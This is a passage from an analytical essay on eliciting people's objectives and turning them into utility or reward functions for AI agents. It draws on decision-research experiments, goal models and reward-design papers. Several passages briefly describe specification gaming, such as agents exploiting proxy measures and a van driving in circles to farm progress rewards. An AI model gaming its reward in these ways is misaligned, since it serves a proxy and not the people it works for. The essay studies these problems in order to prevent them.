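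The designer has to ask the passenger why they want to avoid tolls before replacing "avoid tolls" with "minimise cost". One passenger might want to save money, while another might avoid toll roads because cameras there photograph number plates. An agent that minimised the second passenger's costs would take the toll road whenever the fuel it saved was worth more than the toll.

The measures capture the objectives only imperfectly. For example, a car that brakes hard to avoid a cyclist has a higher peak acceleration than one that passes within a few centimetres. When an agent could game one measure, Shi and Knox suggest using several, so that it could score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the person intended. They break an objective that has no measure into more concrete parts, and they replace a measure that designers cannot observe during training with something earlier in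 the chain of causes.

That last remedy brings means objectives back into the reward. If the simulator doesn't model breakage, the reward might penalise speed instead, and the agent would again take the slow road on dry days for no benefit. Shi and Knox go on to choose among the measures and fit weights to them, but they report no experiment or user study, so it is still unclear whether their questions lead to better reward functions than a designer's first guess.

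### Goal models

Requirements engineers work out what software has to do before anyone builds it. They ask why something is needed to find the goal it serves, and how that goal can be met to find the necessary steps. They record the answers in a goal model, a diagram that breaks each goal into subgoals and tasks. In an AND refinement, the goal requires all the parts. Delivering a parcel, for example, requires collecting it, driving it to its destination and handing it over. In an OR refinement, any one part is enough, such as driving by one of two possible roads. The model also contains softgoals, such as security or low cost, which concern how well the system does its job. Links marked from ++ to −− show whether a task helps or harms each softgoal.

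*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) applies a notation of this kind, i* (pronounced "i-star"), to agents built on language models. The goal "Execute Tool" has an AND refinement into four tasks: parse the call, validate its parameters, execute the action and return the result. Validation helps security and safety. Execution adds to cost and harms security, because the action may be unauthorised. A softgoal to contain the agent's actions leads to limits on the files, commands and network addresses it can use. The diagram shows that these limits reduce the agent's capability.

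Yu also includes the operator as a separate party who depends on the system for security, monitoring, cost control and compliance. An interview with the user alone would probably miss some of these needs. In a case study of an open-source agent framework with 129,040 lines of code, Yu measured how widely the code for such concerns was scattered and looked for concerns that the code did not cover. The case study tests the method as a way of organising software, but not whether the resulting agents serve their users better.

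A minus sign between "take the motorway" and "parcel intact" is less informative than a consequence table because it doesn't show when the motorway does harm. Requirements engineers therefore also record obstacles, which are conditions under which a goal fails, such as ice on the road when a parcel must arrive intact. They also record assumptions about the environment that the plan relies on but the software cannot bring about, such as the council having gritted the roads.

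In the consequence table, an obstacle is a column in which some action turns out badly, and an assumption removes a column. If an assumption removes the icy column, the motorway looks best in every remaining context. If the designer has written the assumption down, the agent can at least check it before setting off.

### Priorities that depend on context

People also say that their priorities change with the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a model in which an agent ranks its objectives differently in different settings. The ranking is lexicographic, meaning that the agent compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. In the paper's example, a car puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area, and avoiding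 uneven surfaces first in a construction zone.

They call each setting a context. In their model, the context changes which objectives count most but doesn't affect the probable effects of an action. The contexts in the columns of a consequence table do affect outcomes, as when ice on the motorway changes what happens to a parcel. The formal definition starts from a standard planning problem with states, actions and transition probabilities. It then gives each context its own order of objectives and reward functions, and assigns every state to one context. When a state could belong to several contexts, such as an urban street with a construction site, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies.

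To find a plan, the algorithm first works out the best policy, meaning which action to take in every state, for each setting as though that setting covered the whole map. It then gives each state the action from its own setting's policy. These policies can conflict at the borders between settings, where one may send a robot out of a corridor and the other may send it straight back in. The algorithm therefore checks whether the robot can reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the algorithm recalculates the policies of low-ranked settings while keeping the higher-ranked ones fixed, and recalculates higher-ranked ones only if the problem persists. This is certain to work only if some conflict-free policy exists.

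Rustagi and colleagues tested the method in simulations of an underwater robot, a taxi and a warehouse robot. When the designers supplied the correct setting for every state, the agent always reached its goal. Without the repair step, it did so in 88 per cent of trials with the underwater robot, 95 per cent with the taxi and 83 per cent with the warehouse robot. When the agent had to infer the settings from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert, it succeeded in more than 96 per cent of trials with the two robots but about 63 per cent with the taxi. A small wheeled robot in a mock warehouse failed to reach its goal without the repair step.

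These experiments show that an agent can follow context-dependent orders, but not that anyone wants those orders, because the researchers wrote them. Taken literally, the order for the construction zone would have the car accept any risk to a pedestrian to avoid a little more rough ground. The main comparison is also an odd test of a strict order because it scores each method by its worst result on any objective. This rewards balance, whereas a strict order gives up any amount of a lower-ranked objective for a small gain on a higher-ranked one.

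The highway example may not involve a change of priorities. Rustagi and colleagues say the car can put time first there because highways typically have no pedestrians. Similarly, when the parcel agent can see the road, it takes the motorway on dry days, as if time came first, and the town road on icy days, as if the parcel came first. A single utility function produces both choices. An interviewer who hears "it depends" should therefore ask whether the situation changes what the person wants or only what is at risk. If it changes what the person wants, for instance because the recipient has a plane to catch, the outcomes in the table have to include that fact.

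### Whether elicited outcomes are an alternative to utility

A list of fundamental objectives is enough to choose between two actions when one is at least as good as the other on every objective in every context, as the padded trip is compared with the town road. Without padding, taking the motorway saves time if the road is dry but breaks the parcel if it is icy. An agent that has to choose before knowing whether the road is icy needs some way to resolve the conflict between saving time and protecting the parcel.

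Weights turn the list into a utility function, for example by subtracting one point per minute and 100 points for a breakage. If the chance of ice is 20 per cent, any breakage penalty above 70 points favours the town road. Keeney intended his procedure to lead to a utility function. In *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975), he had already turned the objectives of a firm, Woodward-Clyde Consultants, into a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function with ten attributes. He insists that weights refer to amounts. A sender can sensibly say that one breakage is as bad as 100 minutes of waiting, but it means little to say that the parcel's condition is five times as important as time.

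A strict ordering cannot be represented by a single utility function because, like an absolute ban on breakages, it violates continuity. Suppose the agent compares routes by their chance of breakage and uses average time only to break ties. Then no gamble between an intact delivery in 30 minutes and a broken parcel is exactly as good as an intact delivery in 45 minutes. The gamble is worse if there is any chance of breakage and better if there is none. The ordering satisfies the other three axioms, and we can describe it with two utility functions, using the second only when the first gives a tie.

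In a limited set of options, a large enough weight can produce the same choices as a strict ordering. Suppose average journey times never differ by more than 60 minutes, and breakage risks, when they differ, differ by at least one in a thousand. If each minute counts as one point, any breakage penalty above 60,000 points gives the same choices as ranking options by breakage risk first and journey time second. Such a penalty treats one broken parcel as worse than nearly six weeks of waiting, which few senders would accept if an interviewer asked them.

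With thresholds, the answer depends on what the limit applies to. "Intact within 60 minutes" is a limit on the outcome. If the agent maximises its chance of success, it has a crude utility function, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the sender tightens the limit to 45 minutes, each road succeeds four times in five, and the agent is indifferent between a late parcel and a broken one.

A limit on risk can violate the independence axiom, in which case no utility function over the outcomes reproduces it. Suppose the agent has to take the fastest route with at most a 10 per cent chance of breakage. The motorway is faster but its risk is 20 per cent, so the agent chooses the town road. Now suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a colleague will take the parcel safely by train and the agent won't have to drive. Planning to use the motorway now carries a risk of only 8 per cent, so the agent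 plans to use it. If the colleague then declines, the risk is 20 per cent again and the agent switches back to the town road. Under the independence axiom, the possible train journey shouldn't affect the choice between roads, because it is the same under both plans.

With the 60-minute limit for the target, the town road is the best choice under all these rules at the original chance of ice. The rules give different results when ice becomes less likely.

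| Rule | Ice 20 per cent | Ice 5 per cent | Expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 1 per minute, minus 100 per breakage | Town road | Motorway | Yes |
| Lowest risk of breakage, then least time | Town road | Town road | No, fails continuity |
| Best chance of an intact parcel within 60 minutes | Town road | Town road | Yes |
| Fastest route with at most 10 per cent risk | Town road | Motorway | No, fails independence |

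The sender gave the two slower deliveries utilities of 0.9 and 0.7. At a 5 per cent chance of ice, the motorway therefore has the higher expected utility, 0.95 against 0.89. If the sender also says that the porcelain must never be at risk, that contradicts the earlier answers. The interviewer can show the sender both statements and ask which one to keep.

The remaining option is to leave the trade-off to the agent's judgement, as already happens with smaller decisions. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 conversations between people and language models. It treated each goal as a desired outcome plus a set of checkable requirements, and used a language model to trace who had shaped them. Users did 75 to 89 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. But the models' share grew as the goals became more specific, and in data analysis the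 models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

Kim and colleagues found that autonomous agents added a much smaller share of the requirements than chat systems did. In data analysis, for example, the share was 5.6 per cent for agents and 47 per cent for chat systems. The researchers interpret this as the agents taking less initiative. Because the method identifies requirements from the conversation, it may also have left out details that agents settled by acting.

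A utility function can represent an agent's judgement only if the agent's choices are consistent enough to satisfy the axioms. Even then, the function would reflect whatever trade-off the agent acquired in training. An agent that takes the motorway when there is a 20 per cent chance of ice acts as though a breakage were no worse than 70 minutes of waiting, and the sender may never see that number.

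Eliciting outcomes can therefore supply the content of a utility function. It replaces the function only in some cases, such as when no trade-off arises, when the person accepts a rule that breaks an axiom, or when the person picks from the remaining options without stating a general trade-off.

### The argument for structured elicitation

Whichever rule the designer chooses, an outcome missing from the list will be missing from the agent's objective. This is the main reason to expect a fixed procedure of questions to reduce goal misspecification. The argument has four premises:

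1. People have wants that they can state.
2. Structured questions draw out wants that people would otherwise omit.
3. The additional wants survive translation into the agent's objective.
4. The agent then acts on them.

People may not form some preferences until they see a result. A sender who has never thought about where the courier should leave a parcel may form a strong opinion only after finding it under a hedge. An interview before the delivery could not have recorded that opinion, although asking what might disappoint the sender might have prompted them to form one.

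The benefit of structured questions also depends on what people would have said without them. If the sender would have mentioned the porcelain anyway, the interview takes up time and adds nothing. Testing the second premise therefore requires comparing the structured list with an unaided one. The additions also have to matter to the person, because an interviewer who presses for more items may get some that the sender mentions only to be helpful.

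Designers may choose a poor proxy or the wrong weight when they translate an additional desired outcome into a utility or reward function. Adding objectives can even do harm, because each one needs a measure, which gives the agent something else to exploit.

Finally, goal misgeneralisation can keep the agent from pursuing even a correct objective. More encouragingly, the language-model agents that Huang and colleagues tested nearly always followed written constraints.

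Losses at these stages compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the questions recover 80 per cent of the wants a person would have omitted, the designer translates 80 per cent of those correctly, and the agent acts on 80 per cent of those correctly translated. Only about half of the omitted wants would then affect what the agent does. An experiment that shows only that people write longer lists would not measure the losses in translation and action.

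## Whether people can say what outcomes they want

Decision researchers have tested how fully people can list what they want, mostly with business students choosing a school or an internship. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked students to write down every objective that mattered to them in such a decision. The students then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the ones relevant to them. They marked each ticked item that matched something they had already written, and the unmatched ones were the objectives they had left out.

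| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already on the student's own list | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, chosen earlier | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, chosen earlier (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, not yet chosen | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, the students left out just over half of the objectives they later called relevant. Those choosing an internship did no better, even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people.

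The objectives people left out were important to them. A week after making their lists, the executives ranked their ten most important objectives. Thirty-five per cent had left out the one they ranked first, and 79 per cent had left out at least one of their top five. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for those they had written themselves.

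Ticking a box is easier than remembering an objective, and a long list encourages people to agree. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and were unlikely to give high ratings to items they had ticked only to look thorough. They also added a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the internship ratings, and its average rating was only 2.9. But that item never appeared on the master list, so the study doesn't show how many students would have ticked it. It was also easy to reject, because few interns expect to mentor anyone.

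The master lists mixed means with fundamental objectives, and the difference matters for an AI agent. "Enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" were separate items, so a student who had written only "get a good job" might have counted one of them as missing. An agent that knows the student wants a good job can work out that a better CV would help, but it can't work out a fundamental objective that nobody has mentioned, such as a parcel arriving intact. The researchers deliberately did not separate the two kinds, so the share of fundamental objectives that people omit could be well below half. However, they think that students matched items too generously, as when one matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making networking contacts, which would make the lists look more complete than they were.

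A business case had a similar result. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, which its parent company was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. He spent around an hour with each, asked about customers, shareholders and society in turn, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, of which the average executive had named 14. The managers agreed as a group that the combined list described what the company wanted, but nobody asked each of them separately which objectives they would have chosen from it. The case is weaker evidence than the student experiments that people forget their own objectives, but it suggests that an agent working for several people needs to hear from more than one of them.

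### Prompts that lengthen the list

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49 per cent described thinking too narrowly and 36 per cent described thinking too little. The researchers also divided the objectives from the 2008 experiments into four categories. In the study of 62 MBA students, the average student had written 2.60 objectives in the category they covered best, compared with 1.84 if their objectives had been spread evenly. This difference overstates the evidence for narrow thinking because the researchers ranked each student's categories by the number of objectives written, so the top category would have averaged more than 1.84 by chance alone.

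They then tested remedies on 295 MBA students, who first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. One group simply reviewed its list. The others read that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more with a little thought.

| Request after the first list | Average number added | Students who added any |
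|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Message, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Message, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Message, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Message, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Message, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking "Anything else?" therefore works poorly unless people believe they have left something out. The students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their first ones (7.23 against 7.28). The message may have influenced these ratings, because it had told nearly all of the students that the missing objectives would be just as important.

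The table also counts every listed item, and a new item may restate an earlier one. An experiment with 20 doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic gives a better estimate of how much a second round recovers. On average, they listed 7.25 objectives unaided and added 4.5 after seeing category headings. They later ticked 21.9 items on the master list, of which their first lists had covered 9.6. The additions covered another 2.9, or about a quarter of what the first lists had missed. If questions recover only a quarter of omitted wants, instead of the 80 per cent assumed in the earlier illustration of compounding losses, the share of them that affects the agent falls from about half to about 15 per cent.

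Showing people sample objectives can make them overlook more of their own. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, some saw four sample objectives before they began, three of them about reputation or ranking. These students missed an average of 10.8 relevant objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples anchored the students on similar ideas. Students who had category headings from the start wrote longer lists than the blank-page group but missed just as many objectives, so the headings seem to have made their answers more specific but not more complete. An AI agent that opens with "Do you care about speed, price or carbon emissions?" is also offering samples, so it may elicit fewer of the user's own objectives.

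Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list first, try to double it, and look at a ready-made list only at the end. The ready-made list was the most productive prompt in these experiments, since it brought up every omission they counted. But they counted omissions only against that same list, so the experiments can't show how much it lacked. Students in the first MBA study wrote, on average, 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on it.

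### Choosing one gamble and paying more for the other

Listing wants is only part of what an interviewer asks for. To resolve conflicts between them, the person also has to say how much each one matters, and the answer can depend on how the interviewer asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of gambles with nearly equal average winnings. One pair was:

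| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe bet** | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| **Long shot** | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose the gamble they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning each gamble separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A selling price is supposed to be the sum that is exactly as good as the gamble, so someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet.

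On average, students priced the safe bets 7 cents below their average winnings and the long shots $3.56 above. For this pair, that would mean prices of $3.88 and $7.50. A student who acted on both answers would buy the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the preferred safe bet and sell that for $3.88. The student would end up with no gamble and $3.62 less, and could then repeat the same trades.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people handle the two tasks. When setting a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not far enough. When choosing, they have no such starting point and can compare the gambles feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of gambles and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this explanation. Differences in the amount to lose affected people's choices but not their bids, while differences in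 the amount to win affected their bids but not their choices. Reversals were less frequent with buying prices, which were much closer than selling prices to the gambles' average winnings.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. In a third experiment, 14 students received individual training, played for real money, and made every choice and set every price three times. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including on gambles that lose money on average.

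In a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concluded that people often don't have a ready-made preference for a question to reveal. They work one out while answering, by a method that depends on the question. The argument for elicitation depends on people being able to say what outcomes they want, and for some trade-offs they can't, because they have no settled preference to state.

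### Four questions that should give one answer

The gamble questions that analysts use to measure utility run into the same trouble. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, start from the equation behind every such question:

U(S) = p·U(G) + (1−p)·U(L)

Here S is a certain outcome, G and L are the better and worse outcomes of a gamble, and p is the probability of G. An interviewer fixes three of the four quantities and asks for the value of the fourth that would make the person indifferent between S and the gamble. Asking for S is called the certainty equivalence method, and asking for p, as in the standard gamble, is called the probability equivalence method. In theory, the choice of quantity makes no difference.

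They checked this against 28 utility functions for money or investment returns from five earlier studies. Certainty questions and probability questions gave nearly opposite results about people's attitudes to risk. Of the 17 functions from certainty questions, 16 showed people seeking risk when outcomes fell below a target, and 13 showed them avoiding risk above it. Of the 11 functions from probability questions, only 2 showed people seeking risk below the target, and only 3 showed them avoiding it above.

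The studies had used different people, which might explain some of the gap. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes a test that puts both questions to the same person. If someone says that $400 for certain is as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and the interviewer later asks what chance of the $1,000 would be as good as $400, the answer should be 50 per cent. *Bias in Utility Assessments* also used both methods and found sizable, systematic bias that varied with the probabilities and amounts in the question.

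The sender of the parcel answered probability questions and gave a 45-minute delivery a utility of 0.9. With a certainty question, the interviewer would instead fix the gamble at a 90 per cent chance of an intact parcel in 30 minutes and a 10 per cent chance of a broken one, then ask what guaranteed delivery time is equally good. A consistent sender would say 45 minutes. If the sender says 38, a 45-minute delivery must be worth less than 0.9. If it is worth 0.8, the motorway beats the town road by 0.80 to 0.78, which reverses the original result, so the route would depend on which type of question the interviewer chose.

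The published version of the paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, demonstrates this effect and four others in experiments. Answers also depend on the probabilities and amounts in the gamble, the wording, whether the interviewer mixes gains and losses, and whether the person is taking on a risk or passing it to someone else.

*Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* asked people about air pollution policies that differed in cost to consumers, illness and deaths. Their direct assessments of the outcomes were quite stable over two weeks, which is some evidence against the idea that people invent their preferences each time they are asked. But if the question itself biases the answers, it would distort them the same way both times, so repeating it can't reveal the bias.

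### Which approach this hurts more

This inconsistency directly affects numerical utilities, because their numbers come from questions like these. It affects a list of outcomes less, since everyone who faced the safe bet and the long shot would presumably have listed the same two wants, to win more and to lose less. They were inconsistent only about how to weigh them. A designer who only lists outcomes therefore avoids the problem until wants conflict and the agent needs weights.

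Even so, omissions look like the more serious problem for an agent. A distorted weight changes the agent's choice only when the options are close. The sender's 0.9 can drop to 0.825 before the other road becomes the better choice. An omitted outcome gets no weight in any decision, however large the stakes. A second method of questioning can also expose a doubtful weight. If the two methods give the 45-minute delivery values of 0.85 and 0.9, the town road is better under both and the agent can go ahead. If the values fall on either side of 0.825, the agent can ask the sender to choose between the two routes. No comparable check reveals an outcome that neither the sender nor the interviewer has thought of.

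One weakness of an outcome list is that the interviewer can add to it. Someone who reads "is with an organization that I am passionate about" on a master list may tick it because it sounds like something they ought to want. The agent would then accept lower pay or a worse location to satisfy a want that came from the list.

### Improvement or suggestion

Defenders of structured elicitation can reply that a preference formed during an interview may be better than the one the person held before. For example, reading "provides flexibility for personal interests during the summer" on a list may remind a student of a sister's wedding in July, which already mattered to the student.

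Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether people have improved their answers or just followed a suggestion. After the experiment, the experimenter interviewed 11 students whose choices had contradicted their prices and tried to persuade them to change their answers, becoming more directive if they resisted. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could drain their points by trading with them. Two refused to change anything. One student explained that a gamble's value had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". The nine who changed their answers may have corrected a mistake, or they may have wanted the interview to end. The trading argument doesn't settle which answer was wrong, because changing either the choice or the price can make the two consistent.

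Varying the interview would be more informative. People who start from different prompts should end up with similar answers if reflection brings them closer to what they care about, but should stay near their starting points if the interview is suggesting the answers. *Bias in Utility Assessments* found that explicit anchors could change both the size and the direction of the bias, which looks like suggestion. For outcome lists, researchers could give people different master lists and see whether the items they keep a month later still depend on the list they read. They could also add items that hardly anyone would want and count how often people tick them, which was not tested by the bogus objective in the internship study.

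Asking for reasons helps test a single answer. The student with the wedding can connect flexibility to something that mattered before the interview, while someone who ticked an item because it sounded admirable may have little to add. This is only a partial test, because people can invent reasons when pressed. An answer is more convincing if the person would also give something up for the item, for example by accepting lower pay for the free weeks.

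None of these experiments used an AI interviewer, but there is good reason to run them with one. Language models readily propose requirements, as the chat systems that Kim and colleagues studied did. An interviewer built on such a model could offer every user a list of plausible wants, and most users might simply agree. It could also do things that a paper questionnaire can't, such as withholding its suggestions until the user has run out of ideas, changing their order from one user to the next, and recording who raised each item first. The agent could then ask the user again about its own suggestions before acting on them.

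## Building a reward function from outcomes

Even after the sender has listed the outcomes and said how much each matters, an agent that learns by trial and error needs a numerical reward for each step. A delivery takes hundreds of steps, such as leaving the depot, joining the motorway and braking at a junction, but the sender cares only about how the whole trip turns out. The designer has to divide the value of the trip among the steps, and a bad division can make the agent behave wrongly even if the sender listed and weighted the outcomes correctly.

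### From the value of a trip to the value of a step

The rewards always add up to the right total if the reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history, which is the full record of what the agent has observed and done. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this works for anyone whose preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The drawback is that the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before it. With the sender's utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.7 for trips of 30, 45 and 60 minutes, a 15-minute traffic jam gets a reward of −0.1 if it lengthens the trip from 30 to 45 minutes, but −0.2 if it lengthens the trip from 45 to 60.

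Designers usually want a Markov reward function, which is simpler because it depends only on the latest step: the state the agent was in, what it did and the state that followed. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this holds for Markov rewards, a designer can express any set of wishes as rewards for individual steps without losing anything.

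Bowling and colleagues work out when it does hold. Their answer is that preferences between gambles over histories must satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose A and B are two ways a trip could go, and t is a step that comes before either. The fifth axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends only on t:

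u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

(They state the axiom as indifference between two gambles, so that it doesn't presuppose a utility function.) They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount factor γ give every history its utility by the rule

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The discount factor may vary from step to step, whereas most reinforcement learning uses a constant one.

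The sender's preferences break the fifth axiom. Let t be the traffic jam, A the 30-minute trip and B the 45-minute trip. A is better than B by 0.1. If the jam comes before each trip, the trips take 45 and 60 minutes and the difference is 0.2, so γ(t) would have to be 2. These preferences are reasonable, since the recipient may have to go out at one o'clock. The designer can fix this by letting the agent see a clock, so that a minute late in the trip counts as a different step from a minute early on. The reward can then subtract a total of 0.1 over minutes 31 to 45 and a total of 0.2 over minutes 46 to 60.

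Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for goals that penalise variation in the result. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. To keep the total steady, it has to choose the opposite of what it received, so its state must include the first number. Adding information to the state doesn't help with a cap on the risk of breakage, because such a cap can violate independence, one of the original four axioms.

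### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by looking for tasks that a Markov reward can't capture. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the agent's state is only its position, no Markov reward scores the four acceptable behaviours, one for each direction, above all others.

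Their smaller example, in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states, shows why. Suppose the van must go out by one road and return by the other, and the reward for the return trip doesn't depend on the road it took out. The two round trips acceptable to the sender together use each road once on the way out and once on the way back. So do the two round trips that use the same road both ways. Both pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the two acceptable trips can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the state also records which road the van took out.

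Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly all of the small environments they tested, which typically had four states and three actions. For each environment they drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours and checked whether any sets had no matching reward function. They also give an algorithm that finds a matching function, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time, but the designer has to know the environment. A task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them, which is a problem for a courier that wants to train one agent for several cities.

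A sender who cares only about the wait and the parcel's condition avoids most of these problems. Abel's examples concern how the agent behaves along the way, and a reward function can express the van example once the state includes the relevant fact. When the objective is a list of outcomes, the designer must make sure the state contains whatever those outcomes depend on, such as the time since departure.

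Markov rewards are one of many ways to state an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of these formalisms across all 289 ordered pairs. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The table gives some of the limits the paper reports.

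| Way of stating the objective | How it scores a policy | Something it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of step rewards | A ranking in which a tiny change of policy makes a sudden difference |
| Average reward | Long-run average reward per step | A difference that shows up only early on |
| Linear temporal logic | Chance that a statement about the whole run is true, such as "the parcel always stays dry" | A strict ranking of three fully predictable policies in a predictable environment |
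| Any function of whole histories | Expected value of one number per history | "At least a 50 per cent chance of success, and more makes no difference" |

The last row covers every von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over histories. Any such function that favours success assigns it a higher utility than failure, and so always ranks a 60 per cent chance of success above a 50 per cent chance. A formalism that applies a further function to the expected total can express the threshold. The threshold is the same kind of requirement as the rule that accepts any route with at most a 10 per cent chance of breakage.

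A designer can't simply choose the most expressive formalism, because Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can, in general, optimise the ones at the top of their ranking. One of these formalisms needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 functions for an agent with ten states and four actions. But they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise, and they considered only policies that depend on the current state. For the parcel, an ordinary utility function with a clock is enough unless the sender insists on a limit to risk.

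### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

A reward function that expresses exactly what the sender wants can still be useless for training. Suppose the reward depends only on the outcome, with 1 if the parcel arrives intact and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts by steering at random may never reach the address, and so never receive a reward to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, note that rewards which exactly match a task's true measure are often sparse in this way, so experts usually replace them with denser ones.

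Reward shaping speeds up learning by adding rewards that guide the agent along the way, but it also builds the designer's ideas about method into the objective. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, sum up the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". They list driving rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each is a reasonable habit, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

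True outcomes can also conflict with each other. For example, a reward for saving fuel discourages the car from accelerating, even when that would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that with the right weights, the benefit of avoiding a collision far outweighs the extra fuel used. Giving up some of one true outcome for more of another can leave the person better off overall, whereas giving up a true outcome to stay in the centre of the lane gains them nothing.

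Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a safe way to add hints in 1999. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. For each move from s to a new state s′, the agent receives the usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the (constant) discount factor. Over a whole trip the discounted extras cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. If the potential is zero once the task has ended, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No policy can change that amount, so the extras leave the ranking of policies as it was, and any policy that was best without them is still best with them.

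Suppose the address is 20 kilometres away, there is no discount, and the potential is minus the number of kilometres left. The van gains a point for every kilometre it gets closer and loses one for every kilometre it gets further away, so any route that reaches the address earns 20 points in total. If the designer had rewarded progress without penalising retreat, the van could have earned points forever by driving in circles. Knox and colleagues describe this loophole as common.

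The same method fixes the earlier mistake of subtracting 20 points for driving at motorway speed, which sent the van along the town road on dry days. If the designer makes speed part of the potential, the van loses 20 points when it joins the motorway and gets them back when it leaves, so the choice of road depends only on the real outcomes. But the method guarantees only that the hints don't change the best policy. It can't correct an error in the underlying reward, and an agent that stops learning before it finds the best policy may still behave differently because of the hints.

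### How experts write reward functions

Knox and colleagues looked at how often researchers follow this kind of advice. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. They studied ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the people who wrote them. They could not do every check for every paper.

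| Check | Papers checked | Papers that met the description |
|---|---|---|
| Reward includes shaping | 19 | 13, and arguably 2 more |
| Shaping kept separate from the true reward | 8 | 0 |
| A parked car scores higher than one that crashes halfway | 9 | 2 |
| Reward requires safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old | 9 | 0 |
| Researchers found the reward by trial and error | 8 | 8 |
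| Paper fully describes the reward and the learning problem | 10 | 1 |

For the comparison with drunk teenagers, Knox and colleagues used the standard gamble in reverse. They calculated the probability implied by each reward function instead of asking a person for one. Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. Driving then scores the same on average as staying parked if one trip in three succeeds, so the reward function favours driving even if the car crashes on almost two trips out of three. Even under the most cautious of the nine functions, driving would score at least as well as staying parked with a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk teenagers do.

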